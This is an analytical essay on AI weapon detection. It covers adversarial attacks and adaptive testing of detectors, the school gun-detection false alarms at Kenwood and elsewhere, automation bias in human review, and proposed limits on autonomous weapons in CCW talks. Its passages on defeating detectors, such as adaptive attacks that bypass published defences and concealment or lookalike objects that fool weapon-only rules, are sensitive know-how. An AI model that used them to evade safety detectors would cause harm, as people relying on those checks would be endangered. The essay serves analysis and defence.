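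A blanked area large enough to cover a patch may also cover a small weapon beside it, such as a 17-pixel pistol, in which case the proof fails for patches in that position. Every extra copy of the image also adds another chance of a false alarm. *PBCAT* describes certified methods as slow and limited to very small changes.

Even a perfect certificate would cover only the changes named in its proof, not a coat over the gun, a dismantled gun or footage from a darker room. A guarantee against hiding a weapon also does not prevent someone from making a harmless object register as one.

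### Testing against someone who knows the defence

A defence changes the detector, so the best attack on the old detector is usually not the best attack on the new one. Write S(a) for the defended detector's score when the attacker uses alteration a, and a₀ for the alteration that worked best before. Then

S(a₀) ≥ min S(a)

where the minimum is over everything the attacker could do. A test that reuses a₀ measures the left side, but protection against a determined attacker depends on the right side. The gap can be large. A filter that removes busy, high-contrast patches may do very well against old attacks and fail as soon as someone adds smoothness to the list of things the computer optimises.

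New attacks have defeated some published defences. Winter and colleagues describe SCEME, a program that learns which objects normally appear together and flags combinations that don't fit. A later attack, ADC, produces images that fool the detector while passing such checks. Liu and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of recognising altered images. *PBCAT* reports similar failures among defences that filter patches or smooth the network's internal features, and treats adversarial training as the more reliable choice.

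In a fair test, therefore, testers should have access to the defended detector and be able to compute a new attack against it. They should also measure false alarms and accuracy when there is no attack, since a detector that flags every bag would catch every hidden weapon. The result is still only an upper limit on security, because someone else may find a better attack, but it is much tighter than the limit from a test on old images.

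Official American approval of airport equipment shows that it met limits on both misses and false alarms with the items in the test. Because both are limited, a developer cannot reduce one simply by accepting more of the other. The public descriptions of these limits do not call for testing with an attack computed against the software. The detailed procedures are secret for good reason, so an outsider cannot tell whether the testers try one anyway.

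Approval may also slow retraining. A developer who learns of a new attack can quickly add it to the training data, but retraining may also change how well the detector performs on ordinary bags. An authority can require a full new test each time, which leaves the old weakness in place for longer, or accept small updates with less testing and risk missing a new fault.

There seems to be no compulsory national test of either rate for products sold to American schools. The federal case against Evolv concerned its advertising. Consumer law of that kind can punish a false claim, but it doesn't require a scanner to find any particular share of weapons, and it is usually enforced after schools have bought the product.

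A school that has staff carry test items through its doors can make the test adaptive without optimised objects. After each attempt, the staff learn whether the item raised an alarm and change how they carry it before trying again. The school may learn more about deliberate concealment from ten such attempts than from a hundred identical ones.

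## From an alarm to an armed response

Software that mistakes an object for a gun does not send armed police on its own. In American schools, several people usually handle the alarm first. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes how this works with Omnilert's camera system:

1. A security camera records the scene.
2. The software estimates how likely it is that an object is a gun, and drops findings below a threshold.
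3. Omnilert's own staff review the remaining findings and forward those they approve.
4. The school's security staff look at the video and an enlarged picture, and decide whether police should come.
5. Police respond.

Someone hiding a gun has to defeat only the first two steps, but a false alarm leads to an armed response only if the reviewers also accept it or are bypassed.

The competing system from ZeroEyes has fewer steps. The company's staff validate an image, and the alert then goes automatically to local police. According to Undark, the whole process supposedly takes less than five seconds.

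### Kenwood High School

The false alarm over a bag of chips happened on 20 October 2025 outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, where four students were waiting for a ride home from football practice. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*. The dispatch time comes from the students' lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

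| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert's system sends an alert to school and police staff |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The district and the students suing it agree that the cancellation came before the call to the police, so the reviewers reached the right answer about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. In Ray and Boitey's account, however, the principal called the police before the review was over, and CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* puts the cancellation after the search.

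An earlier review had failed. An Omnilert spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company verified and forwarded it "within seconds", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. According to the complaint, the software's confidence was 90%.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the next month, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, covered the findings in detail. According to the report, the software responded to the position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip, and not to the bag. Omnilert had attributed the alert to the way light fell on the bag. Both may have contributed, much as an ordinary object and a posture that suggested a gun together triggered the handgun detector by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues.

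Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The report says zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. She noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds. The district said it had trained principals in person, but it supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify the training.

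The information also changed as people passed it on. The principal wrote that the object might not be a weapon, according to *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, UA.News' summary of Ars Technica reporting. According to the district's timeline, the first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. If both accounts are right, the report that reached the officer included neither her doubt nor the judgement of the three people who had cancelled the alert.

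### The lawsuit and the repairs

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials on 17 November 2026. According to the complaint, as recounted in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers, who had not seen the cancellation, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

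WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports two further allegations that matter for deciding which link failed: that the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. The district has said that the principal did not know about the cancellation. No court has ruled on any of this. Omnilert apologised to the students, said that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, and plans to respond in court. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reports that the district still uses the system in all its schools.

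A better classifier might have prevented this particular alert, but it would not have repaired the link that failed after the cancellation. A lawyer for the students told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that is one per camera every two years or so, which is already a low rate for each camera. The expected number of armed responses to cancelled alerts in a year is

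N · q

where N is the number of cancelled alerts and q is the chance that a cancelled alert brings police anyway. Twelve a day makes N about 4,400. If q were 1 in 5,000, the county could expect roughly one such response a year. Halving either number would halve the risk. But retraining the software on images of chip bags lowers N only for chip bags, while a reliable cancellation lowers q for every harmless object, including one that somebody has designed to cause an alarm.

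The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required notifying police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit describes this as more than 99% false positives. The two are not quite the same, since an alert about a police officer's pistol would be correct but require no response. Still, if Omnilert's staff had approved those alerts first, as they did at Kenwood, the company's review lets through many images that the school then has to reject.

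The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system and requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This addresses the failure more directly, because a screenshot from the app could still reach the police without the cancellation, but a dispatcher who had to look up the alert would find the cancellation.

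### Lawton Chiles Middle School

In December 2025, ZeroEyes' software flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each finding before they notify anyone, but the alert went through and the school went into a "code red" lockdown. In a message to parents quoted in Jacobs's *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, the principal wrote that there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school. Her request suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a gun, though she did not say so outright.

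Here the human review failed. Training a detector on more pictures of musical instruments might teach it to ignore a clarinet carried normally, but would help less if the student was aiming it. In the earlier camera example, a 66 cm clarinet 20 m away would be about 55 pixels long and only 2 or 3 wide. Its keys would be invisible, and it would look much like a gun barrel.

A reviewer working from the same picture has the same problem. They can wait for a clearer frame or ask someone at the school, but either takes longer than five seconds. A lockdown is easier to reverse than an armed confrontation, so a school could reasonably lock its doors on weaker evidence than it would need to send officers towards a particular student.

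### Antioch High School

In the Antioch shooting of January 2025, Omnilert's system raised no alarm. Futurism reports that the company's chief executive said the weapon was not visible and denied that the system had failed to recognise it. The company's statement to Undark was narrower, covering only the cameras running gun detection. Omnilert has since recommended that schools turn on detection for every eligible camera.

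According to the complaint described in NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, a school district spokesman gave a different explanation, saying the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". If the spokesman was right, a sharper camera or a classifier that handles small objects better might have helped, but if the chief executive was right, no classifier could have. The company's statement also leaves open the possibility that a camera without the software recorded the gun, in which case connecting that camera to the software might have been enough.

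On 1 May 2026, a student injured in the shooting sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. He alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known that camera placement, distance, angle, lighting and visibility limited the system, according to NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company*. He also alleges that after the shooting Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts. If this is true, it shows that the company changed its claims, but it is weaker evidence of what the company knew when it sold the system.

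Human review could not have made up for the miss, and even a prompt alarm might not have stopped the shots. The student fired for 17 seconds, while at Kenwood the police arrived two minutes after dispatch. To prevent the shooting, the system would have had to detect the gun well before he opened fire, and a person can keep a gun out of sight until then without knowing anything about the software.

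### What people see when they have to hurry

At Kenwood, the company approved the image within seconds, while the district's reviewers took a minute or two and rejected it. The extra time may have helped, though this is only one case and the district's staff may also have known the school better. In experiments, psychologists have found that time pressure changes how people identify weapons.

In *Prejudice and Perception*, Payne (2001) briefly showed people a Black or a White face, then a picture of a gun or a hand tool to identify. When they could take their time, they identified guns faster after a Black face than after a White one. When they had to answer in about half a second, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

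Payne separated two causes of error with a simple model. Let C be the chance that a person really distinguishes the object, and A the chance that they answer "gun" when they fail to. Then

- chance of answering "gun" to a gun = C + (1 − C) · A
- chance of answering "gun" to a tool = (1 − C) · A

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C. Suppose that after one kind of face people answer "gun" to 80% of guns and 30% of tools, and after another kind to 75% and 25%. C is 0.5 in both cases, but A falls from 0.6 to 0.5. People are equally good at telling the objects apart and differ only in how they guess. Payne likewise found that the face affected A but not C. The deadline lowered C, so people guessed more often.

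In *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, Correll, Park and colleagues (2002) used a video game in which Black and White men appeared with guns or with harmless objects such as phones and wallets. Players had to "shoot" only the armed men. They were quicker to shoot an armed man if he was Black, and quicker to hold fire on an unarmed man if he was White. When players had less time to decide, the difference appeared in their errors. In one of the studies, Black and White players showed about the same bias.

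Later results are more mixed. In a 2007 study by Correll and colleagues, police officers distinguished armed from unarmed men better than civilians did and showed less racial bias in their errors, though their reaction times still showed some. A 2015 meta-analysis by Mekawi and Bresin found small average racial differences in speed and in readiness to shoot. But in a more realistic simulator used by James, James and Vila (2016), officers were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed White ones. The size and even the direction of the racial effect evidently depend on who takes the test and how. A safer conclusion is that people make more mistakes about weapons when they have less time.

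The Kenwood students are Black, and their race is also an issue in the dispute. According to The Banner, the inspector general found no bias in the software, on the grounds that it does not consider race or gender. But a detector that does not use race as an input can still make more errors for some students than others, for example if dark skin and a dark object have little contrast in poor light. Measuring this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. The finding also does not cover the decisions people made after the alert. The student's grandfather asked whether the principal would have called the police about White students, and these experiments cannot be used to determine that for a single decision.

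### How an alert changes the judgement

A reviewer who receives an alert already knows that the software has classified something as a gun. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied the effect of such advice in a flight simulation. People with a usually accurate automated aid sometimes followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. When the aid failed to report an event, they were also more likely to miss it than people working without the aid.

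A long run of false alarms can instead lead reviewers to trust the software too little. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Someone who has rejected hundreds of harmless images from a school may likewise reject a real gun too quickly.

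A message can also affect how the responding officers act. Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, sent officers to a simulated call in which a man pulled a phone from his pocket. Officers told by the dispatcher that he appeared to be holding a gun were far more likely to shoot him than those told he appeared to be on a phone. This is probably the experiment closest to Kenwood, where the officers expected an armed person.

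No one appears to have published a test of how an alert from a school gun detector changes a reviewer's judgement. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing trained reviewers the same footage with and without an alert, varying the time available, and including harmless objects, replicas and real guns. The test would also show how well reviewers can correct deliberate false alarms. Reviewers should easily reject an object such as the rifle-labelled turtle if they trust their own eyes more than the label, but a good replica would be harder to reject because it looks like a real gun in the footage.

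### What review and deterrence are worth

Omnilert defends its design by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, so the software should send anything that could be a firearm to a trained person. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold. If missing a gun is 10,000 times as bad as sending a reviewer a false alert, an image is worth reviewing whenever the chance that it shows a gun is above about 1 in 10,000, even though nearly all such alerts will be false.

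The calculation depends on how well the review works. If an armed response to a harmless student is 5,000 times as bad as a needless review, and one false alert in 5,000 leads to such a response, a false alert does twice as much harm on average as it would if review always prevented one. The software should then send an image only when the chance of a gun is above about 1 in 5,000. The weights are invented, but a school can't sensibly choose a threshold without knowing how often its reviewers' decisions fail to reach the police.

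Some evidence suggests that these systems find real weapons. Carder (2026) reports in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* that one district's system identified six real firearms. In Baltimore County, a councilman who had called for a review of Omnilert later said officials had shown him cases in which it helped prevent bad outcomes. Neither account includes the number of visible guns the software missed. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that firearm detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

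Deterrence is harder to measure, because a student who leaves a gun at home produces no alert. Seminole County's school district, which includes Lawton Chiles and pays $250,000 for its ZeroEyes subscription, calls the system an effective deterrent but gave Jacobs no figures on confirmed threats. The system could plausibly deter someone who would otherwise show a gun to threaten people, but it is less likely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who knows that the cameras cannot detect a gun under a jacket. A district could look for a deterrent effect by installing the cameras in some schools before others and comparing weapon incidents between them. Shootings are too rare for this comparison, so the district would have to count guns found by means other than the cameras.

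## Rules that allow force only against a detected weapon

Police who answer a school's gun alarm can look at the student before deciding whether to use force, but an autonomous weapon can strike without anyone looking at the target. Proposals to regulate such weapons therefore try to specify in advance what the software may attack on its own, and several would allow it to attack objects but not people.

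### Machines against machines

John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed a rule of this kind in the mid-2000s. He told NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the centre, that he had pursued the autonomous use of weapons since late 2002. His slides, *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, begin with the problem that the armed forces kept an operator "welded" to every armed unmanned system to avoid killing someone by accident. This raised costs and limited performance when they wanted to use many systems at once.

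Canning's solution was to let the machine act alone, but only against part of what the law allows an army to attack:

| Possible target | What the law allows, in Canning's summary | What the machine may do alone |
|---|---|---|
| A thing that is a military objective | attack | attack |
| A person who is a military objective | attack | nothing; a human operator takes control |
| Any other person or thing | no attack | no attack |

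His example for the second row is an attack meant to disable the enemy's command structure. An operator could switch the same machine between the two modes.

Canning argued that the Navy had long used weapons that target other weapons. Its Phalanx guns automatically shoot down missiles that get past a fleet's other defences. The CAPTOR mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, detected submarines by sound and launched a homing torpedo at them, but did not respond to surface ships. Canning described such weapons as targeting the bow or the arrow but not the archer, with any deaths a secondary consequence.

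These precedents show that the United States had accepted automatic attacks on some machines, but they give much less support to Canning's hope of disarming an enemy without killing anyone. An incoming missile has nobody on board, but a torpedo that sinks a submarine will probably kill the crew.

### The person holding the rifle

A rifle is a harder case than a submarine because one person is usually holding it. Canning's machine would identify the weapon and warn the holder that the weapon was about to be destroyed. It could use non-lethal means to make the person let go, such as Active Denial, a beam that painfully heats the skin, and would then destroy the weapon. An enemy could survive by abandoning the weapon, but would die if they kept using it.

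The slides quote Major R. Craig Burton, a US military lawyer, who said that an army could often target the gun or the person holding it and "legally there's no difference". The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* described in 2007 what this seems to allow. A robot could decide to destroy an AK-47 and treat the holder's death as collateral damage, and no human would have to approve either. When someone is holding the weapon, the version of the rule aimed at weapons may therefore have the same result as the version aimed at people.

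Burton's remark covers people the law already allows an army to attack, such as enemy soldiers, but not a farmer who keeps a rifle to guard livestock. The farmer is not a military objective, and normally neither is the rifle. To determine whether it may destroy a rifle, the machine would first have to identify who is holding it, which is the judgement Canning wanted to leave to humans. The problem hardly arises with tanks, because civilians rarely own working ones.

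The Register also doubted that the rule could work in air defence, where radar may not distinguish a crewed jet from a missile and waiting for human approval could be fatal. But a fighter jet is itself a weapon, so under Canning's rule the machine needs no approval to shoot it down, and the pilot is in the same position as the submarine's crew. The rule therefore gives people little protection, since it requires approval only when a person is the intended target, not whenever someone is likely to die.

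Canning foresaw that enemies might trick the machines into killing the wrong people, and he wanted the machines to record their sensor data as evidence.

### From a type of target to a sensor reading

Canning's rule refers to weapons, but a machine can respond only to the sensor readings in what Article 36 calls its "target profile". The machine treats anything that produces those readings as a target, even if its designers did not intend it to.

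Mines show how much depends on the choice of profile. An anti-personnel mine may explode under a weight of 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under 150 kg. A person on foot would rarely be heavy enough to set off the anti-vehicle mine, but a loaded farm cart or a bus would be. Canning noted that anti-tank mines cause much less controversy than anti-personnel mines, which he attributed to anti-personnel mines staying lethal for decades. Anti-tank mines can also stay lethal for a long time, so the difference in profile probably explains more. In talks on anti-vehicle mines, some states objected to fuzes so sensitive that a person might set them off.

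Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. Suppose such a weapon will strike one vehicle, and is equally likely to strike any vehicle with a running engine in its search area. With M military and C civilian vehicles there, the chance of hitting a military one is

M / (M + C)

If 8 armoured vehicles and 2 civilian lorries match a weapon's target profile, the chance that a matching vehicle is armoured is 80%. If 30 more civilian vehicles that match drive into the area, the chance falls to 20%, although the weapon is working as before. A commander therefore needs to know what matches the profile and what is in the area, and the traffic can change after launch. Article 36 argues that a commander who destroys civilian vehicles could not be excused on the grounds of not knowing that they matched.

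The organisation therefore proposes that states prohibit systems that can change their own target profile, systems whose profile people cannot effectively understand, and systems that target people. Users of all other systems would have to understand the weapon and control where and for how long it operates.

Whether a neural network could satisfy the requirement of understanding is debatable, because nobody can tell from its numbers which patterns trigger a detection. But under Article 36 a commander needs to know only the practical effects of the sensor values, not the values themselves, and developers can learn much about those effects by testing the detector on many other objects. They can't test everything it might encounter, so states would have to decide how much testing is enough for understanding.

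The proposed ban on targeting people has a different basis. A machine that selects people by sensor reduces them to data points and kills them for matching a profile, which Article 36 considers dehumanising even when every victim is an enemy soldier. Moyes distinguishes this objection from an objection to all harm to people, so a munition that recognises tanks could remain legal even though it kills their crews.

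### Military objectives by nature

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, wants similar limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature".

The phrase comes from the legal test for attacking an object. Under Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Nature" refers to what the object is, "purpose" to how someone intends to use it later, and "use" to what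 it is doing now. The ICRC gives the examples in the first two rows of this table, and the others follow from the definition:

| Object | What could make it a military objective | By nature? |
|---|---|---|
| Tank, warship, missile or military radar | nature | yes |
| Civilian bus carrying soldiers | use | no |
| Bridge that an advancing army must cross | location | no |
| Hotel that an army plans to turn into barracks | purpose | no |
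| Ordinary pickup truck carrying fighters | use | no |

All five may be lawful targets. The ICRC is concerned that some of them can stop being lawful targets while still looking the same. The bus may drop off the soldiers and return to its normal route before the weapon strikes, but it will still match the target profile. A warship doesn't change to civilian use that quickly. The ICRC therefore claims only a "significantly lower risk" for objects that are military by nature. A tank in a museum still matches the profile, and destroying a burnt-out one may offer no military advantage.

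The limit would put an army at a military disadvantage, most of all against an enemy that fights mainly from civilian vehicles. The army could not send an autonomous weapon after a bus full of enemy soldiers, though a human could still order an attack on it. Some objects are also borderline. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to it might count as military by nature or only by use, and none of the ICRC's examples is a personal firearm.

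The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Human rights law lets police use force only when strictly necessary and as a last resort, and the ICRC thinks a weapon triggered by sensors would probably be incompatible with that.

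The proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This wording closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine, but the ban also covers any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents" a person. It would clearly cover a robot that fires on anyone holding a rifle. It would probably also cover Canning's robot, which fires at the rifle. A rifle lying on a table would match that robot's target profile too, but the ban applies to a weapon's use as well as its design, and rifles on a battlefield are mostly in someone's hands. The second limit would be a further obstacle, because the robot would have to tell an army's rifle from the farmer's.

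### The Pentagon's own rule

A government can also restrict its own forces without a treaty. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets the policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 version requires enough testing to give confidence that these weapons will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned only adaptive adversaries. The directive does not set a pass mark or list the countermeasures that testers must try.

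It also does not ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it treats them more strictly in one respect. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks are exempt if they select only objects as targets. This is close to Canning's distinction, but the approval covers the weapon as a whole, whereas he wanted an operator to control each attack on a person.

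### What the expert group agreed

International talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

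According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the GGE's 2023 report said that states should limit the types of target a system can engage. This limit leaves the choice of types to the user, who might choose warships or lorries. In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) kept this limit and narrowed the user's choice by telling states to restrict the weapons to "military objects".

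The ICRC cites this draft as an earlier version of the limit it wants, but the draft's term "military object" is looser than "military objective", which the law defines. A "military object" could mean a tank or anything an army is using, including the bus. By July 2026 the restriction had been removed. The ICRC complained that the July draft had neither this limit nor a ban on targeting people, and proposed a sentence for each.

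The final report seems to contain neither a ban on targeting people nor a list of permitted targets. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, mentioned neither when he summarised the report in the meeting that the United Nations transcribed as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. (The UN's transcripts are automatic and unofficial.) He listed a definition, existing law and related prohibitions, human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. At the same meeting, Austria said that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, so the group probably didn't add strict new limits at the end.

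The December draft said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing or acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In den Bosch removed a paragraph on this subject because neither "shall" nor "should" could win consensus. He explained on 3 September, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations.

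The definition matters for any weapon-only rule because it determines which weapons the elements cover. In the December draft, a lethal autonomous weapon system is one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood the final wording:

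- What counts is what a system is capable of, not the purpose for which someone designed it.
- If the people planning an attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, the system may fall outside the definition.
- If they have given the system only a class of targets, and it decides which members of that class to attack, it remains inside.

A munition programmed to destroy any tank it finds in a valley therefore counts as autonomous, even though a human chose tanks as the target. Any machine that follows Canning's rule would also count, because "enemy weapons" is a class of targets. The elements do not prohibit such machines merely for being autonomous, but any future rules built on this definition would apply to them.

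### Reasons for and against binding rules

Russia told the September meeting that existing law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further bans or restrictions. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. It also claimed that these weapons could greatly reduce the harm war does, though it gave no figures. According to ThePrint, the United States also argues that existing law is sufficient.

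Supporters of new rules agree that existing law applies but dispute whether it is sufficient. In den Bosch told ThePrint that some states see gaps in accountability, because the law places duties on states and people but not on machines. Austria warned that without common rules, countries would interpret the law in many different ways, and that technology was moving too fast for another round of discussion.

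Existing law forbids attacking a soldier who surrenders, but it does not specify how reliably a machine must recognise surrender before an army may use it. One state's lawyers could therefore approve a weapon that another's would reject. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would remove that question, but it would also forbid some attacks that are lawful now, including any in which an autonomous weapon would do less harm than artillery. Whether the ban would be worthwhile depends partly on how often such cases arise, and neither side seems to have good evidence on this.

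Türkiye joined the consensus but said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It read even the sentences containing "must" as restating duties each state already has, and it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also insisted that the report does not restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data.

That last condition would make a limit on types of target hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but the list of objects a weapon may attack is in its software, and an update can change it quickly. Without access to the software, or tests that the owner permits, other states would have to judge compliance mostly from what the weapon hits. Voluntary limits have the same problem, so it does not by itself favour either side.

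### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the elements. Before the meeting, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it.

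Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because, the conference's president said, some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument about how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews.

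This wording may matter for the ICRC's limits, which go beyond existing law. States that oppose the limits could argue that an instrument about applying the law should not contain new bans. Supporters could reply that "other possible measures" leaves room for them. Anews reports that after the conference the ICRC again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

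The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. It was some progress from the previous review conference, in 2021, which also failed to agree on negotiations and produced only a vague mandate to consider proposals over ten days of talks the next year. Human Rights Watch, in *Killer Robots* (2021), blamed that result mainly on Russia, the United States, India and Israel.

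The number of states in favour depends on the proposal. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) listed more than 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. At the conference it counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly calling for negotiations on an instrument. None of these groups can overrule an objection within the CCW. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that several great powers have consistently opposed new rules while weaker states have formed coalitions to press for them, and that together these patterns hinder the compromises that consensus talks usually produce.

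The supporters could instead negotiate elsewhere, for example through the General Assembly. Other states banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions in treaties outside the CCW. A separate treaty could include both of the ICRC's limits without the consent of Russia or the United States, but it would not bind either country unless it joined.

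## What deception does to a weapon-only rule

Suppose an armed robot follows a weapon-only rule, which lets it fire at anyone its detector flags as armed. It operates in a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom carry weapons. The detector flags 90% of the armed people and 1% of the unarmed ones. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as for any other alarm.

| Situation | Armed people flagged | Unarmed people flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
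|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Armed people hide their weapons | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| Armed people hide their weapons and 200 unarmed people carry lookalikes | 30 | 297 | 9% |

In the second row, concealment cuts the detection rate to 30%. In the third, 200 unarmed people also carry objects that always register as weapons, perhaps because someone gave them out. The other 9,700 unarmed people still cause 97 false alarms, for a total of 297.

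Concealment alone raises the unarmed share of the robot's alarms from 52% to 77%, although the robot flags no more unarmed people than before. If the robot hit everyone it flagged, it would hit 1.1 unarmed people for each armed one without deception, 3.3 with concealment, and 9.9 once the lookalikes were in use. The law of war forbids attacks that can be expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military advantage. Concealment leaves the harm unchanged but removes two-thirds of the advantage, so a commander's judgement of proportionality no longer holds if it was made before people began hiding their weapons.

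The commander might not notice the change. Alarms fall from 189 to 129 when people hide their weapons, but that drop could also mean that some of them had disarmed. To find out, someone would have to search people the detector had not flagged.

Even the first row looks hard to reconcile with the law. As Article 36 points out in a 2019 policy note, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a lawful target must presume that the law protects that person, and an alarm that is wrong more than half the time hardly removes the doubt.

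### Moving the threshold

The robot's operators could change the detector's threshold. Suppose a strict setting flags 10% of hidden weapons and 0.1% of people carrying nothing suspicious, while a loose one flags 60% and 5%.

| Threshold | Hidden weapons flagged | Other unarmed people flagged | Lookalikes flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 200 | 5% |
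| Unchanged | 30 | 97 | 200 | 9% |
| Loose | 60 | 485 | 200 | 8% |

The strict setting avoids most accidental flags, but it misses most real weapons and still flags lookalikes. The loose setting finds twice as many weapons as before but flags five times as many people who carry nothing suspicious.

No other threshold would do much better. Even one that flagged all 100 armed people and nobody by accident would still flag the 200 lookalikes, so only a third of the alarms would be right. A threshold can separate weapons from harmless objects only if the weapons usually score higher, but concealment lowers the weapons' scores, and a good lookalike scores as high as a weapon in plain view.

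A better detector might learn to recognise the lookalikes, but whoever hands them out could then use better copies or real weapons that don't work. In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) mentions children forced to carry empty rifles. A detector that flags such a child has correctly identified the rifle.

### What the rule rewards

Under this rule, an armed person who hides a weapon cuts the chance of being flagged from 90% to 30%. The rule depends on a single observable fact, so people have an incentive to change that fact. Hiding a rifle would help a soldier much less against an enemy who also used uniforms, vehicles and intercepted radio messages to identify targets.

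Lookalikes protect armed people differently, by using up the robot's ammunition. Suppose the robot can hit only 50 of the people it flags, in random order. On average it would hit 24 armed people without deception, 12 when they hide their weapons, and 5 when unarmed people also carry lookalikes. An army that sets out a wooden launcher as a decoy pays for it, but here the robot hits unarmed people, who may not know what the objects they carry are for.

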